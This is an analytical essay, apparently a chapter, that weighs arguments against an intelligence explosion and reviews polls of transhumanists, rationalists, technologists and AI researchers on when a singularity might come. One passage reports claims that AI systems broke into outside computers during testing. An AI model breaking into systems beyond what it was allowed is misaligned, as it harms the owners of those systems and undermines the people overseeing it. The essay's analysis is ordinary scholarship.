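In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave an early argument that progress would get harder. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They said that understanding the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require a massive acceleration of science.

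Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. They observed that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but "a very long time" from now (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a web page of excerpts).

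The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, and expected brain scanning to make this possible for minds. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but engineers made progress by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without copying a brain or having a detailed theory of one. The complexity brake may still hold in neuroscience, but it did not stop progress in AI. Allen may still be right that human-level AI will not exist by 2045.

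Thorstad's more general argument, which does not depend on the brain, is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take longer. Research on drugs, crops and computer chips has followed this pattern. He thinks AI systems doing research would face it too, because the remaining problems would be harder whoever worked on them.

Gwern, a writer on AI, quotes a numerical example of this idea from the technologist Ramez Naam. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

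This reasoning contains a slip, because by the same rule a team of intelligence 1 could not have built an AI of intelligence 2. If we adjust the rule so that the team could, the AI can build a successor of intelligence about 2.8 in the time the team took. The next one reaches about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Each machine improves on the one before, but the gains shrink and no explosion follows. But the calculation leaves out copying. A company that ran a thousand copies of its AI would have far more labour than one machine provides.

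Bostrom's model shows how much depends on difficulty. He divides the design effort that goes into AI, O, by the difficulty of improving it, R, to get the rate at which intelligence I grows:

dI/dt = O/R

If the AI does the design work, optimization power (O) rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence (I). If the difficulty (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Then dI/dt is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

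Bostrom uses Moore's law to support the assumption that improvement gets easier. He supposes that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant, since doubling chip capacity came to need about eighteen times as much research. This removes Bostrom's evidence for the assumption.

However, this does not show that the feedback must fail. Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold. If the number of researchers had grown even a thousand-fold, it would have far outpaced an eighteen-fold rise in difficulty. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might, because they run on the chips. The argument therefore depends on whether the supply of research labour grows faster than the work gets harder, and diminishing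 returns alone can't settle that. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman and Davidson built diminishing returns into their models of growth, and both models can still produce an explosion.

### Bottlenecks and the environment

Even if ideas stayed easy to find, one slow step could limit overall progress. If AI made nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps in improving AI to remain slow. People have to mine materials, build factories and generate large amounts of power, and he finds it implausible that all of this could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

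Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which is the sort of compression Chan and colleagues have in mind. The bottleneck argument therefore rules out unlimited acceleration but still allows a limited speed-up, whose size depends on how much of the work stays slow.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and the environment is currently the main limit on people's intelligence, so a better brain would not by itself achieve much more. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of the argument in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

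*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using tools and other artefacts. People have made enormous progress in techne while human intelligence has changed little.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the environment almost supernaturally. Yudkowsky called this a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share the planet and its raw materials with people, but they have not built a civilisation in which to store anything. He also pointed to the then-recent rapid progress of Go programs, which had happened without any AI redesigning itself.

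A forum post, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, responds to the claim that no intelligence is general. Perhaps no mind could cope with a completely random universe, but a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this one, which is far more orderly.

Chollet's argument is stronger against a single brilliant machine that improves itself in isolation than against the automated workforce that AI companies hope to build. Language models learn from the writings of a whole civilisation, and thousands of copies could share code, computers and results, so they would have much of what Chollet says a lone brain lacks. They would still have to wait for experiments on real materials and real patients. On that point, his argument supports the case for gradual change more than the claim that an explosion is impossible.

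### Physical limits and S-shaped curves

Thorstad observes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips risk overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth in hardware must therefore slow, but these facts don't show how capable AI would be by then, particularly if its software kept improving.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tries to say where the limit is. He argues that natural growth follows a logistic or S-shaped curve, on which the rate of growth depends both on the growth so far and on the growth still to come:

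dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here M is the ceiling and a sets the steepness. While X is small, the bracketed term is close to one and the growth looks exponential. As X approaches M, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

Modis calculates that the S-curve differs noticeably from an exponential, by about 15 percent, once the growing quantity reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. He treats this as the latest possible position for Kurzweil's "knee", the point at which growth begins to seriously affect society. The ceiling is therefore at least about seven times the level at the knee. In his three historical cases (American oil production, Moore's law and world population), it is at most 14 times that level, which he considers too little for a singularity.

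Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but expects a new one to take over whenever an old one flattens. Modis answers that a series of S-curves also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italy built its railways in three, and in each case the waves together formed one larger S-curve.

Modis is right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever. His estimate of the ceiling is much less secure, because it assumes that the curve has already begun to bend by the time its effects become serious. Data that still fit an exponential reveal very little about how high the ceiling is. For example, the S-curve Modis fits to population in the twentieth century stays below 10 billion people up to 2100. The one he fits to the past two thousand years has a ceiling more than a hundred times higher, reaching 1.75 trillion by about 2700, though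 he says this figure could be wrong by 75 percent.

Some of Modis's forecasts have failed too. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, but it is now well over half. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's newest large chip then had about 3 billion, which implies a limit of about 24 billion. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022, far above that limit, although the comparison is rough because Modis tracked only Intel's processors.

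Modis's criticism of one of Kurzweil's charts has held up better. The chart used dates that Modis had collected for milestones in cosmic and human history, from the Big Bang to the internet. An exponential fitted to those dates predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, which did not happen. Modis's S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033. If the language models of the early 2020s count as that milestone, it came about a decade early. Modis admits that the data are weak and that milestones may seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better.

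Modis also argues that societies restrain runaway trends without anyone planning it. For about sixty years, road deaths in the United States stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people, although the number of cars kept growing. Governments and AI companies might react to dangerous AI in a similar way, and OpenAI has already paused some training. But Modis does not explain the mechanism very clearly, and an intelligence explosion that took months would leave much less time to react than sixty years of driving did.

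### Measuring gains in intelligence

Thorstad also questions whether more computing power makes machines proportionately more intelligent. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

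The straight lines depend partly on the scales. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each time. Neither number measures intelligence, and the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on which one is plotted.

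Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had done so. The length of the research tasks that AI can complete is now a reasonable candidate. It has risen steeply since 2023, so this part of his case is out of date. The link between computing power and performance remains in doubt, because companies used rapidly growing amounts of computing power to achieve the rise, and a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

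### Doubts about current methods

Other critics think the field is using the wrong methods. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger.

Narayanan expects AI self-improvement to work well when a computer can measure the result, such as whether a change makes a system faster or cheaper. He expects it to be weaker on tasks whose results are hard to check. Creativity, for example, has no clear test, and he thinks language models are nowhere near the great scientific insights that connect apparently unrelated fields. He suggests, drawing partly on Chollet, that this may be because people store ideas in a form that lets them recombine the parts unusually freely.

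Narayanan allows for a few counterexamples in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Discoveries in mathematics are a weak test of his argument because others can check a proof. A better test would be whether AI can choose research projects that turn out, a year later, to have been worth doing. If AI's research judgement keeps improving as the AI Futures Project expects, and without new methods, his objection will be much weaker.

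If the critics are right about language models, the forecasts for 2027 are probably wrong, since they depend on current trends continuing. A later explosion would still be possible. LeCun himself works on other methods, and an AI good only at programming and running experiments could help people find such methods.

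## What futurists and people in the technology industry say they expect

It is hard to test whether many futurists expect a singularity, because nobody keeps a list of futurists. Pollsters have questioned members of certain organisations, readers of certain websites and conference attendees. Most respondents volunteered, and the pollsters asked very different questions. Most of the polls are more than ten years old.

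### Transhumanists

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain. The lowest figure for belief in a singularity among them and their sympathisers is a mistake. In September 2009 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with many transhumanist readers, asked visitors to its website which of several predictions they agreed with. Treder (2009), in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, reported that 6 percent agreed that "a technological singularity is certain to occur before the middle of this century". He withdrew the figure after a reader pointed out that he had misread the polling software's percentages, which gave each statement's share of all the agreements recorded, not the share of respondents who agreed with it.

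A statement's share of the ticks could be much smaller than the share of readers who agreed with it. If 100 readers each ticked five statements, there would be 500 ticks. A statement that 30 readers ticked would get 6 percent of the ticks, even though 30 percent of readers agreed with it. If each reader ticked only one statement, the two shares would be equal. Treder did not say how many statements the average reader chose, so his figures don't show how many readers expected a singularity.

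Even a correct count would have understated how many readers expected a singularity, because the statement used the word "certain". A reader who gave a singularity a 90 percent chance by 2050 should have rejected it, as should one who was sure a singularity would happen but expected it in 2060. Treder acknowledged that the institute had deliberately worded many of the statements to emphasise certainty, which he thought was too common in such discussions. The poll was therefore better at identifying dogmatic believers than at counting people who thought a singularity likely.

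IEET's *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010) reports that in another reader poll, an overwhelming majority expected emerging technologies to keep developing quickly over the next 15 or 20 years. Many people who reject the singularity would accept this much weaker claim.

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 to find ten statements that people could use to check whether they were transhumanists, and more than 1,100 members responded. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that 95 percent of members believed people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities. It also reports that 92 percent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78 percent would consider moving their minds to computers if they had no other way to remain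 conscious. None of the ten most popular statements predicts a singularity or gives a date. Transhumanism, as these members understood it, is mostly a view about what people should want and be free to do, so someone can hope to live for centuries and still doubt that the technology will arrive in time.

The association did ask for a forecast in its third survey, released in January 2008. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports that almost a third of respondents predicted "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" because of emerging technologies. In 2013 the IEET put nearly the same statement to its readers, with the date moved to 2050, and more than 400 people took part. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports agreement from 52 percent of those who supported singularitarianism, the movement built around the singularity,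 and 31 percent of the rest. Almost half of the respondents were supporters, so roughly 41 percent of the whole group must have agreed.

The statement describes something close to a globally transformative event but doesn't mention AI, so even a person who feared an engineered plague could agree with it. The word "cataclysmic" probably lowered the figures by putting off people who expected an abrupt change for the better. Reynolds, a critic of transhumanism, took the word to mean disastrous and concluded that many transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. Some respondents may have understood it only as "very large". The rise from a third to about 41 percent doesn't show that belief was growing, because the two surveys reached different groups and the second allowed five more years for the change to happen.

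Hughes found that this statement was the one in the 2013 survey most closely associated with support for singularitarianism. Yet nearly half of the movement's supporters rejected it, and about two in five of the people who accepted it did not support the movement. He acknowledged that it was unclear what supporters meant by the singularity. A third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, and some transhumanists dismiss it as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture". Hughes expected rapid advances in AI but thought people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff.

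About half of the respondents called themselves technoprogressives, a mostly left-wing group who want democratic control over new technology. The IEET reports that 63 percent of this group supported singularitarianism, while more than 80 percent supported environmentalism.

The most favourable result comes from a July 2012 survey funded by the Terasem Movement. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, asked 818 respondents what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, and 56.5 percent chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity". Another 25.8 percent expected humans to progress slowly, 13.3 percent expected expansion through the solar system within a century, and just under 4 percent expected extinction. The list had no option for fast progress on Earth without a singularity, so people who expected that may have picked the singularity as the nearest match. Respondents could also choose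 the singularity if they expected it as late as 2112.

Pellissier found his respondents largely through friends. Two supporters of the project, David Orban and Alex Lightman, together notified more than 20,000 online contacts, though some were presumably counted twice. The editor of one website declined to post a link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods. A survey distributed this way reaches people who already follow transhumanists and are interested enough to answer 49 questions.

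### Rationalists

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where AI is a constant subject, have answered a question about the singularity in several community censuses. In recent years the question has been "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?"

| Census | People who took the census | Median year for the singularity | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | not available |
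| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 |

Between 2011 and 2023 the median answer moved 40 years closer, and the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from a century to 27 years. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation, but newcomers with different views may account for much of the shift, since fewer than a third of the 2023 respondents said they had taken an earlier census.

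Respondents gave a date rather than a probability, and the question was worded as if a singularity will occur. One respondent to an earlier census took it to mean the year by which a singularity had a 50 percent chance of happening, and thought that anyone who considered it less likely than that should leave the answer blank. He noted that other people might assume it would happen and so give an earlier year. In 2024, 201 of the 279 respondents answered. The other 78 may have meant "never", or they may have tired of a long survey. If all of them meant "never", the median for the whole group would be later than 2040 but still before 2060.

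The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do, and the median answer was 2030. LessWrong's users therefore expected about ten years between expert-level AI and the singularity. That gap is short by historical standards but much longer than the one in AI 2027, where superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within a year.

If the polls are accurate, between a third and somewhat over half of organised transhumanists expected a singularity or something like it. Most rationalists who gave a date expected it within a few decades. The claim that "many futurists" expect a singularity is therefore fair for these groups. But the idea is more popular in these groups than in the rest of the futurist community, and the polls leave out professional forecasters who study energy, population or business and have no connection with transhumanism.

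### Engineers, founders and AI conference-goers

KDnuggets, a website for professional data analysts, held a poll in August 2009 that drew 144 votes. KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009) reports that 42 percent chose "Singularity won't happen: machines will never become smarter than humans". Another 44 percent thought it would happen and nobody could control it, because a worldwide ban on AI research was impossible. Ten percent expected the smarter machines to be friendly, and 4 percent thought them dangerous enough to justify banning some research.

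Fifty-eight percent of respondents expected machines to become smarter than people. The poll treated this as expecting a singularity, but it didn't ask about acceleration or set a deadline. It would have counted a data analyst who expected AI to overtake people slowly over 300 years. The result is therefore evidence about the first of the four claims, human-level AI, but very little evidence about the other three. It also shows that a large minority of people working in fields close to AI in 2009 thought machines would never surpass humans.

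For *Startups and the Singularity*, an undated Xconomy article, a journalist informally polled about 20 technology company founders and chief executives around Boston, asking whether they believed in "the Kurzweil-Vinge vision of the technological singularity" and expected it in their lifetime. About 55 percent, or roughly eleven people, believed in it, but most of them did not expect to live to see it. This means at most about five of the 20 expected a singularity in their lifetime.

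The journalist called his poll "highly unscientific". He deliberately left out Silicon Valley and people whose views on the subject were already well known. Several people he contacted did not know enough about the idea to comment. He also asked about Kurzweil's and Vinge's visions as if they were the same.

People close to research on human-level AI were more optimistic, at least about AI itself. In August 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal poll on when AI would exceed the human level. The median answer was between 2030 and 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. Two years later Seth Baum surveyed attendees at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, with Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, according to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. They published the full results in 2011.

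Only 21 specialists, at a conference devoted to building general AI, answered the survey. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and becoming superhuman (The Kurzweil Library, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Fifteen expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s (Elhefnawy, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010), but a significant share answered "never" to at least one milestone, most often superhuman intelligence, on which an intelligence explosion depends.

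The choice of conference affected the answers. The AGI-09 team compared its results with a survey done elsewhere, in which 41 percent of respondents thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away and another 41 percent thought it would never come. People who expect AGI are more likely to attend a conference about it, and AI Impacts warns that several of the groups in such surveys probably contain too many optimists. Surveys of published AI researchers are much larger and more recent, and they avoid some of this problem.

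Wishful thinking can't fully explain the optimism about dates. When the Future of Humanity Institute asked people how good or bad the consequences of human-level AI would be, they put most of their probability on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals considered both extremes likely, so the group was not simply divided into hopeful and fearful camps. Someone with those views has as much reason to fear an early arrival as to hope for one.

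Much larger surveys of the industry have covered questions other than the singularity. In the summer of 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 10,000 technology experts, executives and others to say whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. Of the 979 who responded, about 63 percent said it would, according to Elon University's *Survey X* (2018). These answers don't show how many respondents expected a singularity, because a person could expect great benefits from AI without one, or expect one that would leave most people worse off.

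In written comments, an architect at a large technology company described AI as a prerequisite for a world without scarcity. A design researcher at another cited Paul Allen's complexity brake and warned that the current enthusiasm was "not an endless summer". Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did name the singularity in the AI questions of its 2018 developer survey, but a programmer can find the prospect exciting or alarming without considering it likely.

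*Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia entry, lists Jeff Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Gordon Moore among the prominent technologists who dispute that the singularity is plausible. Believers often cite Moore's own law in support of the idea. In a special report by IEEE, the engineers' association, the science writer John Horgan objected that neuroscientists do not understand how a brain produces a conscious mind. He was criticising the version in which people upload themselves to computers, and an intelligence explosion would not require uploading. A list of eminent sceptics is no better a measure of industry opinion than a list of eminent believers, and all these opinions are older than the AI systems that most programmers now use.

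### What company leaders mean by the word

Recent evidence about the industry comes mainly from the heads of its largest companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk later wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and Altman made a similar claim a few weeks after Musk, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

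Hassabis's metaphor puts humanity at the bottom of the climb, so it is consistent with the view that most of the change is still to come. Musk's claim is much stronger. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited as evidence AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. Those events are evidence of how capable AI has become, but they don't show that its progress is running away. To show that, he would need to compare how long successive improvements took.

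Press accounts also differ on what Altman and Musk were claiming. The Week explains Altman's singularity as the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to keep up. Live Science describes a threshold beyond which nobody can predict the technology's progress, and later in the same article says both men think we have passed the point of no return on the way to AGI. These are separate claims. AI could improve itself at a steady, predictable rate that was still too fast for people to follow. People might also be unable to stop the development of AGI for political reasons, even if each step towards it took years.

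Altman's "gentle" singularity allows people to adapt as the technology spreads. His view is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it sounds, although they expect the spread to take decades. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right about a gentler singularity but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. If Szczerba is right, Altman may be using "singularity" for what many people would call rapid progress.

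Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term. He considers a singularity a step beyond AGI, which he says must itself match the best human experts. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten tasks to test for AGI, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Live Science reports that, by this standard, he finds the claim that the singularity has already happened "laughable". He doubts that later generations will identify a single moment as the singularity, and if there is one, he does not expect it this decade. But an AI could fail his test because it wrote poor screenplays and still be good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion.

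Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". These are separate ideas, since whether AI can be conscious has little bearing on whether it can speed up its own development. His remark therefore leaves it unclear how fast he expects AI to improve.

Bostrom suggests that people might enter a singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a large black hole would not notice crossing its event horizon. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement so far, and notes that current AI does not keep learning on the job. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks people could identify a singularity only in hindsight, because every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to someone standing on it. If they are right, neither the ordinariness of daily life nor Musk and Altman's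 sense that something has changed is evidence of whether a singularity has begun.

### Incentives and open letters

Musk and Altman both run companies that gain if investors, customers and recruits believe that AI is about to transform everything. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He blamed the break-ins on badly configured test environments and compared AI that helps to build AI with older tools that engineers used to make better tools. Yet he accepted part of what the executives claim, saying that the point at which AI improves mainly through its own programming and optimisation was "slowly arriving".

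A statement made with a commercial motive is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Commercial motives also don't predict what people will say. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang would benefit from excitement about a singularity as much as anyone, but he dismissed the idea. Company leaders may also have reasons to play it down, since a technology that is escaping human control invites regulation.

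Self-selection may explain what the heads of AI companies say as much as financial interest does. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible is unlikely to spend years leading a company that tries to build it, so these executives would tend to think it possible even if they had no financial reason to say so. For the same reason, their views are a poor guide to those of the much larger number of people who write software, design chips or maintain networks.

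Signatures on an open letter, such as *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, are even harder to read as forecasts. An engineer who gives a singularity a 5 percent chance could sign a letter about the pace of AI development as a precaution. Another might sign because of concerns about cyberattacks or job losses, without considering a singularity. A third who is convinced that a singularity is coming might refuse to sign because she thinks a slowdown would only let a less careful company get there first.

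## What AI researchers and forecasting panels expect

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to interpret than open letters, because the organisers choose whom to invite and ask for dates or probabilities. The organisers typically ask when AI will reach human level, whether an intelligence explosion will follow, and how large the effects will be. News reports mostly give the dates, but only the other two questions are directly about a singularity.

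### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 respondents to the latest survey answered in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. The response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21 percent in 2016 to 17, 15 and then 10 percent.

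Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, lists the year by which respondents as a group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The wait until that date therefore fell from 45 years to about 18 in eight years. This differs from the pattern Müller and Bostrom (2016) described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that forecasts tend to put advanced AI about 25 years away whenever they are made.

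The group figures do not show how widely individual respondents differed in 2023, which AI Impacts pointed out in its summary of the results. Even the combined forecast was spread over decades. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that it gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts asks some participants about HLMI and the others when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the first group gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, while the second gave an even chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. In the latest survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

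These two forecasts can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would let them do. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

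Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The phrase "every task" may make people think of things they could imagine giving to a computer, and "all occupations" may make them think of nurses, judges and plumbers. If so, the later date may reflect more careful thought about the hardest cases, or a failure to imagine how a familiar job could be done differently.

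It would therefore be just as accurate to report that researchers expect human-level AI by 2098 as by 2042. The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Both groups came to expect human-level AI sooner, and the forecast for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098.

The abbreviation HLMI causes further confusion because Müller and Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013, used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", without having to do every task, beat the best people or cost less than they do. Their respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, pairs this easier definition with the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey. That makes the AI Impacts respondents sound more cautious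 than they were, since anyone who expects machines to beat people at every task by 2047 should expect them to match a typical person in most professions before then.

### Whether an explosion would follow

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of it and within 30. The median answers from the 170 people who replied were 10 percent for 2 years and 75 percent for 30. Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions.

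The median answer of 10 percent within two years gives little support for an intelligence explosion, because it is close to what a steady yearly chance would produce. Suppose that, without an explosion, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in each year after HLMI if it has not arrived already. For the total to reach 75 percent after 30 years, that chance must be about 4.5 percent a year, which gives about 9 percent over the first two years.

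Two of the groups in the poll fit the same pattern. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15 percent within two years and 90 percent within 30, and a constant yearly chance would give 14 percent within the first two. The most-cited AI researchers gave 5 percent and 50 percent, where a constant chance would give between 4 and 5 percent within the first two years. If these groups had expected a burst of self-improvement, they should have put much more of the probability in the first few years. Some individuals evidently did, because the mean answer for two years was 19 percent, nearly twice the median. Most respondents seem to have expected superintelligence to follow within a generation, but not quickly.

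AI Impacts tests belief in an intelligence explosion more directly by asking respondents how likely an argument for it is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent thought the chance about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 respondents answered the same question. Again 29 percent chose likely or quite likely, while 24 percent chose about even and 47 percent chose unlikely or quite unlikely.

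Each option stands for a range of probabilities ("likely", for instance, means 61 to 80 percent). Taking the middle of each range gives an estimated average of about 43 percent in 2016 and 44 percent in 2023. Between those surveys the predicted date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but opinion about an intelligence explosion barely changed. With only 299 answers, though, a real change of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

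The question's wording favors the idea of an intelligence explosion more than it appears to, because the argument is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster. Someone might accept that and still doubt that it would. The argument also assumes that AI does nearly all research, so people who reject it doubt more than when AI will reach that point.

In the 2016 survey, the median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. Half the respondents doubted the explosion argument, but that is compatible with these estimates because human-level AI could also speed up technology without an intelligence explosion. The answers suggest that many researchers expected a transformed world but were unsure about the mechanism that singularity theorists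 usually propose.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, and nine were academics or doctoral students. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle, with people as the slowest part.

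All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it were the natural result of automating AI research. They disagreed about when it would happen and how fast, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at AI companies. One company scientist defended the word "singularity" in a sense close to Vinge's original meaning, describing it as an event horizon because they could not picture what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly.

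The definition Field and colleagues gave their interviewees may have made agreement easier. In it, each AI develops a better one "faster and better than the last time", and the result is exponential growth. Interviewees could have accepted this whether they pictured doublings at regular intervals or at ever shorter ones.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 26.2 percent thought this capability already existed, another 21.4 percent expected it within two years, and 2.9 percent thought it would never exist.

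Those percentages represent only 27, 22 and 3 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the true share who think recursive self-improvement exists could easily be anywhere from 18 to 35 percent. They were also a less select group than the AI Impacts respondents, since anyone who had contributed to a preprint qualified.

It is unclear what the 27 people meant. Only about six respondents thought that superintelligence already existed, so at least 21 of the 27 must have believed that AI can improve itself recursively but is not superintelligent. Some may think this self-improvement has only just started. Others may have counted any AI that writes code for its successor, which companies already use. Neither view amounts to believing that a singularity has begun.

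Some of the survey's other answers seem inconsistent. About 22 percent of respondents said that AGI already existed, but only 19 percent said that current methods were sufficient to reach it, and 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found similar doubts about current methods when it surveyed a larger group of 475 people, most of them researchers, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches, which is only one route to human-level AI, would produce AGI.

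### How large the effects would be

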